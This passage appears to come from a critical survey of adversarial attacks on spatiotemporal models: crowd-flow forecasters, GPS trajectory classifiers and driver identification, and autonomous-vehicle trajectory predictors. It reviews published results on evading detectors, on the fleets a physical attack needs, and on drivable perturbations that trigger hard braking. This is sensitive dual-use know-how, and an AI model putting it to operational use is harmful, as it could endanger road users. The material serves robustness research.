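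Ali and colleagues test three types of model on the most recent TaxiBJ period: a plain multi-layer network (MLP), ST-ResNet and the graph-based forecaster TGCN. In the main experiments, each model receives data for the current half hour and the five before it. The attacker has white-box access and tries to push the model's output toward a target forecast. All counts are divided by 1,000 and capped at 1, so the budgets of 0.01 to 0.1 allow changes of 10 to 100 devices per count. The largest change is six times the usual error that Zhang, Zheng and Qi reported for ST-ResNet.

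| Attack | Accepted by the consistency test | Accepted by both tests |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD | 0% | 0% |
| The same attacks, adapted to the detector | 100% | Mostly 80–100% |
| CVPR | 100% | Over 99.7% |

The consistency test catches none of the adapted attacks, because they too use a universal perturbation. The validity test catches at most about a fifth of them in most settings. The main exception is adapted FGSM, which takes only one step. At the largest budget, the detector caught all adapted FGSM inputs to TGCN and ST-ResNet. Flow conservation, at least in this loose form, is therefore a weak defence against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and optimises against it.

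The detector wrongly rejects at most 0.5% of genuine inputs. With one input every half hour, that is at most about one false alarm every four days. The rate could be higher in a live system, because if the operator corrects an earlier count when delayed GPS records arrive, the consistency test would flag the correction as tampering.

The validity test also depends on how movement is counted. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *VLUC*, assemble other flow datasets, including ones for bikes and taxis in New York and crowds in Tokyo and Osaka. Zhang, Zheng and Qi used New York bike data that record where each rental starts and ends. A cyclist can start in one cell and finish ten cells away, so a genuine arrival may have no matching departure within the 5 × 5 square. The detection rates for Beijing taxis may not apply to such data.

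### How strong the constrained attack is

Ali and colleagues measure an attack by the squared distance between the forecast and the attacker's target, so a lower value means a stronger attack. For ST-ResNet at the largest budget, CVPR and adapted PGD both reached about 100, while the adapted FGSM attacks had values up to about 145. These figures don't measure how much the error against the true flows rose, so they can't be compared with the MAE results for road sensors.

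In a separate comparison, the attacker tried to make the predicted inflow as high as possible. CVPR typically produced the highest forecasts for all three models, and its effect was greatest where the original forecast was low. It also generally approached its target in fewer steps than the adapted attacks, which have to balance raising the forecast against a penalty for invalid flows.

TGCN resisted the adapted attacks best. ST-ResNet had the most accurate forecasts on unaltered data but was the easiest to mislead when nobody checked the inputs. Ali and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but three types of model provide little evidence for one, and ST-ResNet did at least as well as the MLP against adapted attacks.

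Even with complete control of the input, the attacker couldn't make the models produce arbitrary forecasts. With a budget of 1, which permits any change, PGD failed to reach two chosen targets exactly on any of the models, and the MLP gave nearly the same forecast for both. Ali and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most half hours look alike. This limitation prevents an attacker from forcing some bizarre forecasts, but a model that can't predict an unusual crowd is also of little use when one forms.

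The ST-ResNet in these tests is a simplified version. The original also uses flows from the same time on previous days and in previous weeks. Ali and colleagues removed these so that all the models would have the same kind of input. An attacker who gained access this morning couldn't alter last week's data, so the original model might be harder to mislead, but they didn't test that model.

### What the constraints cost

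The input holds six half hours of 2,048 numbers each. An unconstrained attacker can change all 12,288 numbers independently and choose new changes for each forecast. With the universal perturbation, the attacker chooses only 2,048 changes and uses them for all forecasts. Calculating departures from arrivals halves that to 1,024, apart from the small adjustments to the shares. This lost freedom explains why CVPR was the weakest attack when nobody checked the inputs.

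A physical attacker can add devices but not remove other people's, so every change must also be zero or positive. Ali and colleagues note that standard attacks often call for negative changes. Faking a crowd is therefore easier than hiding one, although extra devices could still lower a forecast if the model gives some cells negative weights.

The attack also needs many devices. Adding 100 arrivals to all 1,024 cells takes 102,400 arrivals every half hour, three times the number of taxis in the dataset. In their physical test, Ali and colleagues allowed between 500 and 15,000 devices and at most 20 queries to the model. The maximum of 15,000 devices equals about 44% of the taxi fleet, but adds only about 15 devices per cell when spread evenly. With fewer devices, PGD came closer to the target than CVPR, partly because PGD's changes were less valid.

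Those devices also have to keep moving, because a phone that stays in a cell counts as an arrival only once. If the attacker in the three-cell example adds 8 arrivals at B every half hour for a day, 384 devices end up in B, and A and C constantly need new ones. Sending the devices back would solve this, but it would add arrivals at A and C and departures from B, which might undo some of the effect on the forecast. The validity test checks each half hour separately, so it would not detect the growing surplus at B. A running total of arrivals minus departures might reveal it.

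Inflow is the number of crossings into a cell, not the number of different vehicles, so an attacker could also use fewer vehicles. A taxi that crosses the border between two cells every minute would add about 15 arrivals to each cell in half an hour. That would reduce the fleet needed by a factor of about 15 and keep arrivals and departures balanced. Anyone who checked individual trajectories would notice such a taxi at once, but the totals would look normal.

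Ali and colleagues conclude that physical attacks are extremely challenging, citing notably smaller losses in their physical test than in their digital one. But they define a more successful attack as one that gets closer to the target, so smaller losses would suggest that the physical attack worked better, unless the two tests used different targets. The estimated number of devices an attacker would need supports their conclusion better, though it assumes real devices that are each counted once per half hour.

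## GPS trajectories on a road network: attacks on travel mode, driver identity and travel time

Unlike a crowd-flow table, which holds only totals, a GPS trajectory records one trip from start to finish, so anyone with a map can check whether that trip was possible. The first attacks on trajectories took their methods from image research, where perturbed data doesn't have to represent a possible trip.

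### Trajectories treated as images

In 2020, Chen and colleagues attacked models that classify trips by travel mode. They built a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to convert each trajectory into an image-like array. They trained the classifiers on these arrays, then perturbed the arrays with FGSM and fed them back to the classifiers. The perturbations misled the classifiers and also transferred to other models.

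This attack alters an array in which each number may depend on many GPS points. An attacker who can only falsify GPS records would need to find a trajectory that the autoencoder converts into the altered array, and there may not be one. The experiment shows that the classifiers are vulnerable to changes in their input arrays, which is a weaker finding than showing that an attacker could forge a bus trip with false GPS records.

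In 2021, Qiu and colleagues applied FGSM, its iterative version and the one-pixel attack, a black-box method that searches for a single value to change. They used dynamic time warping to measure how far the altered data had moved from the original. Dynamic time warping pairs the points of two trajectories in order, allowing one point to pair with several, and adds up the distances between paired points.

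Adding up how far each point moved is a poor way to judge whether a perturbed trajectory is plausible. On a straight trip with 100 points, moving every point sideways by 1 metre gives a total of 100 metres, and so does moving one point by 100 metres. Ordinary GPS error could explain the first change, but the second puts the traveller on another street for one reading.

Small shifts may still be enough to change the predicted mode, because modes differ in speed and acceleration. If a phone logs its position every five seconds, moving one point forward by 5 metres changes the acceleration at that point by only 0.4 m/s². A 5-metre shift would be hard to distinguish from GPS error.

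Qiu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Security in 5G Networks*, attacked travel-time estimation with both white-box and black-box methods. The perturbation can change the true travel time, as it can when a car really drives its altered path. If a 6 km trip takes ten minutes at 10 m/s, a perturbation that adds a 200-metre detour also adds 20 seconds to the true travel time. An estimate that rises by 20 seconds is then correct, even though it differs from the recorded time.

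All three studies report successful attacks, but their abstracts don't show how much a plausible perturbation would harm predictions. They report no accuracies, no limit in metres on the perturbation, and no check that anyone could have made the altered trip.

### A budget of 16

In *RobTC*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested travel-mode classifiers on Geolife, a Microsoft Research Asia dataset from 2007 to 2012, with about 8,000 trip segments by bike, bus, car, train or on foot. The table gives the accuracy of three ordinary classifiers and their own protected one, each under white-box attack. The momentum version of iterative FGSM adds earlier gradients to the current one, so its steps change direction less.

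| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 81.2% | 21.8% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| LSTM | 83.0% | 22.2% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| GRU | 83.2% | 20.9% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| RobTC | 83.2% | 71.3% | 73.4% | 69.2% |

Random guessing among five modes would be right 20% of the time, so the ordinary classifiers do far worse than chance under the iterative attacks. Perturbations computed with momentum on one ordinary classifier also transfer to the other two, cutting their accuracy to between 26% and 29%.

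How far these perturbations would move a point on a map is unclear. Jia and colleagues rescale longitude and latitude to run from 0 to 1 and set a perturbation budget of 16, which, taken literally, is sixteen times the whole range. They probably mean 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an image, or about 6% of the range. If the range covers a city 50 km across, a point can move by 3.1 km. If they rescaled each trip separately, a point on a trip 5 km across can move by about 310 metres. Either distance is enough to put a car several streets away.

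Their test of smaller budgets is more informative. The GRU's accuracy fell sharply as the budget rose from 0 to 2 and only slightly from there to 16, so modest shifts may cause most of the loss in accuracy. Under the same two interpretations, a budget of 2 allows shifts of about 390 or 39 metres, and the smaller shift might pass as poor GPS reception between tall buildings.

The altered trips are also less believable because the attack can change more than locations. Each point in the attack formula consists of a longitude, a latitude and a time, so as printed the attack also changes the timestamps. Jia and colleagues pad short trips with zeros to reach 100 points, and the formula also lets the attack alter these zeros, which don't correspond to any GPS record.

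RobTC, the protected classifier, has a second network beside it during training. That network is an autoencoder that receives the original trajectory, while the classifier receives an adversarial version. The training loss includes the term

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \lVert h_{i,t} - h^{*}_{i,t} \rVert_2$$

where $h_{i,t}$ is the internal state of the autoencoder after point $t$ of trajectory $i$, and $h^{*}_{i,t}$ is the classifier's state at the same point. Reducing this sum teaches the classifier to represent an altered trip in the same way as the original. Jia and colleagues compare internal states because cleaning the coordinates themselves always leaves some noise, which later steps of a recurrent network can enlarge. They discard the autoencoder after training.

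RobTC also reached 74% to 78% accuracy on perturbations computed on the other classifiers, compared with 64% to 72% for ordinary classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. However, Jia and colleagues limited the iterative attacks to two steps because further steps made plain iterative FGSM transfer less well. A white-box attacker doesn't need transfer and can take more steps, so the 69% in the table is not a worst case.

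### Moving as few points as possible

ST-iFGSM, by Hu and colleagues, perturbs the trajectory itself. Its main target is ST-SiameseNet, which predicts whether two sets of taxi trips came from the same driver. Each set contains five trips with a passenger and five searching for one. The model outputs a similarity score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means the same driver. The attack alters only the searching trips in the second set.

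For a trajectory $\tau$ with true label $y$ and a model $f$, the attacker looks for an altered trajectory $\tau'$ that solves

$$\min_{\tau'} \lVert \tau - \tau' \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tau - \tau' \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad f(\tau') \ne y$$

The first expression counts the altered points, and $\varepsilon$ caps how far each may move. The search runs as follows:

1. The attacker marks every point as open to change.
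2. The attacker moves all marked points one small step in the direction that raises the model's error, clips any that have moved too far, and repeats this a set number of times.
3. The attacker computes the gradient again, returns the marked point with the smallest gradient to its original position and unmarks it.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model gives its original answer again, then keeps the last version that misled it.

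The rule in step 3 is an approximation. A small gradient means that moving the point slightly further would hardly change the error, but the distance it has already moved may still matter.

Hu and colleagues tested the attack on Shenzhen taxi data from July 2016. One test set covered later days for drivers in the training data, and the other included 197 new drivers. The last column of the table below gives the average number of altered points across the five searching trips.

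| Attack | Accuracy, known drivers | Accuracy, new drivers | Points altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.85% | 82.92% | 0 |
| FGSM | 57.59% | 47.93% | 118 |
| Iterative FGSM, 50 steps | 45.49% | 33.12% | 118 |
| Carlini–Wagner, few changes | 46.74% | 34.74% | 51 |
| ST-iFGSM, 1 step per round | 47.66% | 36.25% | 42 |
| ST-iFGSM, 2 steps per round | 46.67% | 34.85% | 35 |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for known drivers, 86.25% without an attack and 47.36% under attack. With either set of figures, ST-iFGSM misleads the model about as often as iterative FGSM while altering less than a third as many points. Using more than two steps per round took longer and brought little improvement.

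Half of the test pairs come from the same driver and half from different drivers, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate. The overall accuracy combines two kinds of error that matter to different people. The model can mistake two drivers for the same person, or mistake one driver for two people. An impostor on a ride-hailing app needs the first error. A model that labelled every pair as the same driver would still be 50% accurate. The table doesn't show how often the first error occurred.

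The accuracy of a second model, which assigns trips to one of four drivers, fell from 89.06% to 59.38%, or from 57 to 38 correct answers on a test set of 64 (16 days for each driver). FGSM altered 145 points instead of 40 and left 39 answers correct, so the small differences between attacks on this model are not meaningful.

### Shifts of a kilometre

The experiments can't show whether the cap on distance keeps altered points on roads, because the data no longer contain exact positions. To protect drivers' privacy, Hu and colleagues replaced each position with a grid cell measuring 0.01 degrees on each side, or about 1 km, and each time with a five-minute interval. An edit moves one step of a trip into a neighbouring cell. In a city, a cell that size contains dozens of streets, so almost any edit is consistent with some road, but there is no way to tell which one.

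Hu and colleagues also removed cells in the sea or that cars can't reach from the city, which left 1,934. The attack has no rule against moving a step into a removed cell.

Leaving the times unchanged doesn't guarantee a possible speed either. A taxi near the edge of its cell can enter the next one by moving a few metres, but the attack on the four-driver model could move a step by two cells, which means crossing the whole cell in between. If the taxi reports its position every 40 seconds and the steps before and after are unchanged, it would have to drive at more than 90 km/h each way.

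The attack on ST-SiameseNet alters about seven points in each searching trip. Altering 35 points instead of 118 is a real gain for the attacker, but the changes are much larger than the few metres of noise that "imperceptible" implies. In effect, they move the driver's search for passengers to different neighbourhoods.

Hu and colleagues also used the attack to retrain the model. They started each training trajectory from a random perturbation, applied the one-step version of ST-iFGSM and updated the model on the altered versions produced along the way. After two passes through the data, accuracy under attack was 76.18% for known drivers and 71.02% for new ones. Accuracy on unaltered trips fell to 80.56% and 75.93%, which means about six or seven more errors per 100 checks.

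The retrained model may be weaker than these figures suggest, because Hu and colleagues don't say whether they computed new perturbations against it or reused those made for the old model. The Carlini–Wagner attack had cut accuracy on known drivers to 46.74%. After retraining, accuracy under this attack was 80.96%, slightly above the figure for unaltered trips. Since the attack no longer did any harm, its perturbations were probably made for the old model. A driver with access to the retrained model could compute new ones, and the reported 76.18% would then be too optimistic.

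### What map matching removes

An operator can check raw GPS positions directly against the road network by map matching, which in its simplest form assigns each position to the nearest street. Suppose parallel streets lie 100 metres apart and a car on one of them travels at 10 m/s, reporting its position every 20 seconds, or every 200 metres. An attacker shifts one of these positions.

| Shift | Street after matching | Distance before and after the point | Implied speeds |
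|---|---|---|---|
| None | True street | 200 m, 200 m | 10 m/s, 10 m/s |
| 40 m sideways | True street | 200 m, 200 m | 10 m/s, 10 m/s |
| 60 m sideways | Next street | 300 m, 300 m | 15 m/s, 15 m/s |
| 40 m forward | True street | 240 m, 160 m | 12 m/s, 8 m/s |

After a sideways shift of 40 metres, the true street is still the nearest, so map matching puts the point back and removes the perturbation. After a shift of 60 metres, the next street is only 40 metres away, so map matching moves the point there. The car must now drive an extra 100 metres on a side street to reach it and another 100 metres to return. The implied speed rises to 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, which is possible on many city streets but suspicious if the rest of the trip was at 36 km/h.

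Map matching thus erases small sideways shifts and enlarges those that pass the halfway line between streets. It leaves shifts along the street as they are, and these alter the implied speed, which a travel-mode classifier relies on. It also can't be used on people who walk through a park or take a train.

A matcher that also considers the route would reject the 60-metre shift. The straight line from the previous position to the shifted one is 209 metres. The drive to the next street is 300 metres, 91 more than the straight line, while the drive along the true street is 200 metres, only 9 less. The true street is therefore the better match, even though it is further from the reported point.

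The attacker can respond by shifting several points in a row. If five successive positions all move 60 metres sideways, only the first and last legs grow to 300 metres, and the four between them stay at 200. The detour still adds 200 metres in total, but it now looks like a driver who took the parallel street for a while. ST-iFGSM instead restores as many points as it can, which leaves isolated shifts of the kind a good matcher corrects. Minimizing the number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how well an attack is hidden on a road network.

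Map matching also hinders gradient methods. Moving a point by a metre usually doesn't change the matched street, so the gradient is zero. If the model uses only the matched streets, the attacker has to choose among streets instead of moving points gradually.

### Swapping streets instead of words

After map matching, a trip is a list of road segments $r = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$. An attack on a model $f$ that takes such lists as input can be written as

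$$\max_{r'} L(f(r'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (s'_i, s'_{i+1}) \in E, \quad d(r, r') \le k, \quad \ell(r') \le (1+\rho)\,\ell(r), \quad |T(r') - T(r)| \le \beta$$

$E$ contains every pair of segments where a driver can legally go directly from the first to the second, so the altered route $r'$ stays connected and obeys one-way streets and turning bans. $d$ counts the segments that differ, which may be at most $k$. The route's length $\ell$ may grow by at most a fraction $\rho$, and its driving time $T$ may change by at most $\beta$. The start and destination stay the same.

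Replacing a road segment in a trajectory is most like substituting a word in text, except that "big" can usually become "large" without other changes to the sentence. Replacing one segment alone nearly always breaks the route, because the new segment has to connect to the segments on both sides.

On a regular street grid, a car can avoid one block of a straight route only by driving around it, which takes three blocks instead of one. Where the route turns a corner, it can change without getting longer, because going one block east and then one block north covers the same distance as going north first and then east. These corner swaps are the closest equivalent to replacing a word with a synonym in text. For a destination five blocks east and five blocks north, they can turn any of the 252 shortest routes into any other. An attacker therefore has many alternatives in a dense city centre, but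 may have none for many kilometres on a motorway.

An attacker therefore has to replace stretches of the route. They could pick two junctions, list the shortest alternative paths between them, discard those that break the limits on detour and time, and try the rest on the model. A gradient may help find the stretches that most affect the prediction, but it can't produce a connected path.

Similarity in meaning is also harder to define for routes. Changing the route doesn't change who was driving, so the correct answer for a driver-identification model stays the same. But it does change the correct travel time, so a fair test would need the time for the altered route, which the recorded trip doesn't contain.

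There is little published evidence on attacks of this kind. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, mentions one called UTCIA (Bai and colleagues, 2025). UTCIA is a black-box attack that uses universal perturbations to target trajectory representations, the lists of numbers into which a model converts trips so that similar trips get similar lists. The same representation can be used for several tasks, such as finding similar trips or estimating their duration, so misleading it could affect all of them at once. The survey describes UTCIA in a single sentence, which is too little to judge how large the perturbations are or whether the altered trips stay on connected roads.

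Han, Yang and colleagues also study attacks on trajectory representations in *Adversarial Reconstruction of Trajectories*, but their attacks recover the original roads from the representations. This exposes where someone travelled but doesn't make the model give a wrong answer.

### Replacing the places people visited

*GHOST* (Yu, Idris and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related substitution problem for check-ins, the records people create when they register their location in an app. The publisher of a dataset alters it before release so that models trained on it predict people's next locations badly. Like poisoning, this alters training data, but the data's owner does it to protect the privacy of the people in the dataset.

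Three rules decide which places may replace a visited one. The new place should lie within 1 km and must belong to the same category, so a café can only become another café. The implied speed from the previous place must not exceed 60 km/h. Among the places that remain, Yu and colleagues give each candidate $p'$ a score:

$$\text{score}(p') = -2 \log S(p_{i+1} \mid p') + 0.5 \log T(p')$$

Both probabilities also depend on the places earlier in the altered sequence. $S$ is the probability that a surrogate model assigns to $p_{i+1}$, the place the person really visited next, so the first term favours replacements that lower this probability. $T$ comes from a language model trained on real check-in sequences, with places treated as words, so the second term favours places that people often visit at that point in a sequence.

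The method then draws a replacement at random, favoring those with higher scores, because someone who had obtained some pairs of original and altered records could more easily reverse a fixed choice. The surrogate trains on the altered data after each of five rounds.

In tests on Foursquare data, a model trained on the altered records predicted the next place correctly 5.4% of the time in New York, compared with 13.8% after training on the originals. In Tokyo, accuracy fell from 18.3% to 5.1%. Using 5% of the original records to repair the rest could raise accuracy to at most 7.3% in New York and 10.1% in Tokyo. Before any repair, PGD under the same three rules lowered accuracy about as much, to 5.7% and 5.0%, so the language model adds little to the effect on unrepaired records.

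The altered sequences are less natural than one would expect from the rules. Where a place has fewer than four candidates, the method widens the radius in steps, up to about 5 km. As a result, 63% of the replacements in New York and 41% of those in Tokyo lie more than 1 km from the original. In New York, the language model assigns an average log-probability per place of −3.83 to real sequences and −10.02 to altered ones, so a typical replacement is about 490 times less probable than a typical real visit. The average for sequences altered with PGD is −10.37, so the extra term makes the replacements only about 1.4 times as probable as PGD's.

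The speed rule is also lenient, because it uses straight-line distances. In the street example above, it would calculate the car's speed as 10.4 m/s, although the car had to drive 300 metres in 20 seconds, which is 15 m/s.

GHOST replaces 86% of the places in New York and 97% in Tokyo. A publisher can change this much because nobody outside has seen the originals. An attacker who wants to mislead a trained model about one trip would have to make far fewer changes, and Yu and colleagues always test the trained model on genuine histories. Their three rules could still serve as a filter for test-time attacks on places or road segments if the distance limit held and speeds were measured along the roads.

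## Vehicle motion histories: perturbations that a car could drive

Anyone with a phone can forge a GPS record, but a self-driving car measures the positions of nearby vehicles with its own sensors, so the most direct way to falsify a vehicle's motion history is to drive a misleading path. An attacker in another car can deviate slightly from a normal path so that the self-driving car's motion predictor predicts a lane change, a turn or braking that does not happen. The planner may then brake unnecessarily. An attacker can also hide a real manoeuvre until the self-driving car has little time to react.

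Researchers mostly study these perturbations on recorded drives. They change one car's past positions in the data, leave the other road users as recorded, and compare the new prediction with the path the car actually took.

### Errors in a chosen direction

The white-box attack by Zhang and colleagues has six versions, one for each measure of error. Two maximise the average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE). The other four push the predicted path left, right, forwards or backwards by maximising

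$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} (p_t - s_t)^{\top} r_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted position, $s_t$ is the actual position, and $r_t$ is a unit vector in the chosen direction. A predicted position 2 metres to the left of the actual one and 1 metre ahead of it adds 2 to the leftward sum, −2 to the rightward sum and 1 to the forward sum. The attacker maximises the leftward average to fake a lane change to the left, or the backward average to fake braking.

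The search starts from a random perturbation and takes up to 100 gradient steps. At each step it rescales the perturbation as described earlier, so that the limits on distance, speed, acceleration and jerk all hold. It also checks these limits across three recorded positions before the altered stretch and three after it, to make the joins look natural.

The attacker has to choose the path before knowing how other road users will move, but this weakens the attack only slightly. In 75 Apolloscape scenes, an attack that relied on predicted movements was 95% as strong as one that used the true movements.

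Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors. FQA uses positions only, GRIP++ adds the car's heading, and Trajectron++ adds a model of vehicle motion and, optionally, a map. Besides Apolloscape and nuScenes, they used NGSIM, a set of highway recordings with five positions a second. The table gives the ADE in metres before and after the attack.

| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
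| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++ | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++ with map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The reported increases average 167% in ADE and 150% in FDE. ADE rose by 443% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape but by only 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM, and by less than 65% in five of the ten cases.

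The directional attacks shifted predictions by an average of 2.03 metres sideways and 3.84 metres lengthwise, and 62.2% of the attacks exceeded half a lane width (1.85 metres). That threshold is much less meaningful for lengthwise shifts than for sideways ones, because a car at 15 m/s covers 1.85 metres in an eighth of a second.

Even with a limit of 0.2 metres per position, the ADE on Apolloscape rose by 86%, and the average lengthwise shift was 1.40 metres. This makes the neural predictors about as sensitive as a straight line through the last two positions. If those positions, half a second apart, move 0.2 metres in opposite directions, the car's apparent speed changes by 0.8 m/s. Over the next three seconds, that shifts a straight-line forecast by 1.4 metres on average, plus the 0.2 metres by which the last position moved.

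### What the planner would do

Three examples with GRIP++ on Apolloscape show how such errors could affect driving. In the first, a car travels alongside the self-driving car and alters its path by at most half a metre over three seconds. The average leftward error in the predicted path grows from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and that path crosses the self-driving car's lane. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, under the planning rules of Baidu's Apollo driving software, the self-driving car would try to brake at 12 m/s², harder than most cars can.

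In the second example, the attacker really changes lanes, but the predictor detects this 2.5 seconds later than it otherwise would. In the third, a car about 10 metres ahead varies its speed slightly. This raises the backward error from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, so the car seems to be braking.

The errors in the first two examples are below the half-lane threshold, so smaller errors can also be dangerous, depending on where they occur. Zhang and colleagues chose these scenes as illustrations, and the scenes don't show how often an attack would lead to hard braking.

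### Perturbing the controls

An attack on positions has to check afterwards whether a car could drive the result. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, perturb the car's acceleration and steering instead, and let a vehicle model calculate the positions. Their kinematic bicycle model treats each pair of wheels as one wheel. In a short time step of length $h$, the car's state changes by

$$\Delta v = a\,h, \qquad \Delta\theta = \kappa\,v\,h, \qquad \Delta x = h\,v\cos\theta, \qquad \Delta y = h\,v\sin\theta$$

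The car has position $(x, y)$, speed $v$ and heading $\theta$. The driver controls the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is one divided by the turning radius. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can trace the prediction error back through the predictor and the vehicle model to the controls.

The attacker first needs the original controls, but two positions a second are too few to calculate them accurately. Cao and colleagues fill the gaps with straight lines, then adjust the controls until the model's path passes close to the recorded positions without implausible accelerations or turns. They then run 30 steps of PGD on the controls, penalizing altered paths that approach other vehicles or move more than about a metre from the original.

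A change to the controls has a lasting effect. An extra 1 m/s² during the first half second raises the speed by 0.5 m/s. Two seconds after the start, the car is almost 0.9 metres ahead of where it would have been and still moving 0.5 m/s faster, unless it has braked in the meantime.

Cao and colleagues therefore test two versions. One fixes the car's state at the start of the history and lets its current position and speed change, while the other fixes the current state. On 150 nuScenes scenes, they compare both versions with the attack by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the ADE in metres.

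| Predictor | No attack | Position attack | Position attack, corrected limits | Controls, current state fixed | Controls, starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

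The original position attack broke the curvature limit in 9% to 14% of cases. With limits from real vehicles, it raised the error by at most 0.07 metres. With the current state fixed, the control attack obeyed such limits and still raised the error by 0.34 to 0.60 metres. Rescaling explains much of this gap, because it shrinks the whole perturbation to fix one impossible turn, while a search over the controls can correct just that turn.

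### Limits that fail at low or high speed

Cao and colleagues attribute the position attack's failures to limits taken from data statistics, and point out that the maximum acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s². However, Zhang and colleagues' limit for acceleration along the road on nuScenes is far below that maximum, at 2.55 m/s², which any car can manage.

The limit on sideways acceleration is a more likely cause. A car at speed $v$ on a bend of curvature $\kappa$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa$. At 1 m/s, the nuScenes limit of 0.94 m/s² permits a turning radius of about 1.1 metres, but an ordinary car needs about 5 metres. This fits an example in the AdvDO study, where a car under the position attack turns almost 90 degrees within a short distance.

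A limit on curvature has the opposite weakness. Schumann and colleagues, who take their limits on control changes from AdvDO, allow the curvature to change by up to 0.05 per metre. At 15 m/s, that adds 11 m/s² of sideways acceleration, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The bicycle model does not represent tyre slip, so it would still allow the turn. An attack needs both limits to keep its paths drivable at every speed.

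### Simulated collisions

To test whether wrong predictions lead to crashes, Cao and colleagues connected the predictor to two planners. A rule-based planner keeps to the middle of its lane. The other samples a range of paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of driving. Each planner either followed one six-second plan to the end or made a new plan every half second.

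| Outcome in 150 scenes | Rule-based, one plan | MPC, one plan | Rule-based, replanning | MPC, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 26 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Left the road | – | 43 | – | 23 |

Replanning prevented about half of the rule-based planner's collisions and nearly half of the MPC planner's departures from the road. The columns with replanning are more realistic, because no self-driving car follows a plan for six seconds without updating it.

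These counts are hard to interpret because the results don't include the same planners without an attack. The other vehicles also replay their recorded paths, so if the self-driving car stops suddenly, the car behind can't brake. The simulation may therefore count rear-end collisions that a human driver would avoid.

Cao and colleagues also weighted prediction errors by how strongly they affect the self-driving car's plan. The weighted average error rose by 40% to 53%, while the ordinary ADE rose by 70% to 85%, so much of the added error was in movements that mattered less to the plan.

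### Choosing what the predictor should expect

Maximising the error doesn't let an attacker decide what the false prediction looks like. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, choose a false future path $Y$ and look for the perturbation that minimises

$$J = \sum_{m} w_m \lVert \tilde{P}_m - Y_m \rVert_2$$

where $\tilde{P}_m$ is the predicted position at future step $m$ under attack. The weights $w_m$ add up to one and grow towards the end of the path, because an attacker who fakes a lane change cares most about where the car seems to end up. In the table, all distances are in metres.

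| Predictor and dataset | Target's average distance from the true path | Prediction's distance from the target under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 2.36 | 0.14 |
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 1.53 | 0.11 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 2.70 | 0.28 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The predictions nearly matched the modest targets, but the attack failed when Tan and colleagues chose a target path much faster than the car's history suggested. That attack would have worked only under looser physical limits.

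Computing one path took 13 to 19 seconds for GRIP++ and over two minutes for Trajectron++. Cutting the search from 100 to 10 steps reduced these times to about 4 and 37 seconds, but this was still too slow for a moving car and made the attack less precise. The researchers suggest that an attacker could prepare a library of paths in advance. Small driving errors might not ruin a prepared path, since with random noise of up to 2% of the spacing between positions, the predictions were still within 0.10 to 0.51 metres of the targets.

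Tan and colleagues use the same physical limits as Zhang and colleagues but give each position its own scaling factor, so one point that breaks a limit no longer shrinks the whole perturbation. However, acceleration depends on three successive positions, so scaling them separately can create new violations. Suppose positions are recorded twice a second and three in a row all move half a metre sideways. If scaling returns only the middle one to its original place, acceleration there changes by 4 m/s², as calculated earlier.

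### Rejoining the recorded path

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *SA-Attack* that perturbing a car's controls makes its path drift away from the original, leaving an unnatural jump where the altered history meets the recorded future. Their attack starts from 20 random perturbations and searches for the most damaging positions, constrained only by the 1-metre limit. It then adds the recorded positions just before and after the altered stretch, and simulates a car that follows these points.

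The simulated driver uses pure pursuit, a standard steering rule. It aims at a point some distance $p$ ahead, which grows with speed, and steers with the curvature

$$c = \frac{2\vartheta}{p^2}$$

where $\vartheta$ is the sideways distance from the car's current heading to that point. For a point 20 metres ahead and half a metre to the side, the curvature is 0.0025 per metre, a bend with a radius of 400 metres. The simulation builds the path from pieces 0.2 metres long and limits how fast the curvature can change from one to the next. This represents the time it takes to turn a steering wheel, which the bicycle model in AdvDO ignores.

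The attack raised the ADE by 120% and the FDE by 82% across five combinations of predictor and dataset. No altered path needed more than 1.8 m/s² of acceleration. In the researchers' own version of the position attack, about 10% of the paths needed more than 6 m/s². The limits set by Zhang and colleagues would permit such acceleration on Apolloscape but not on nuScenes.

The accelerations are low because the algorithm, as printed, moves the car along the whole path at one average speed and samples the path at equal distances. If a car slowed from 10 to 6 m/s during its recorded history, the rebuilt history would show a steady 8 m/s. It would end near the recorded path, but without the braking it would give a predictor little sign that the car was about to stop.

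### Searching among learned driving patterns

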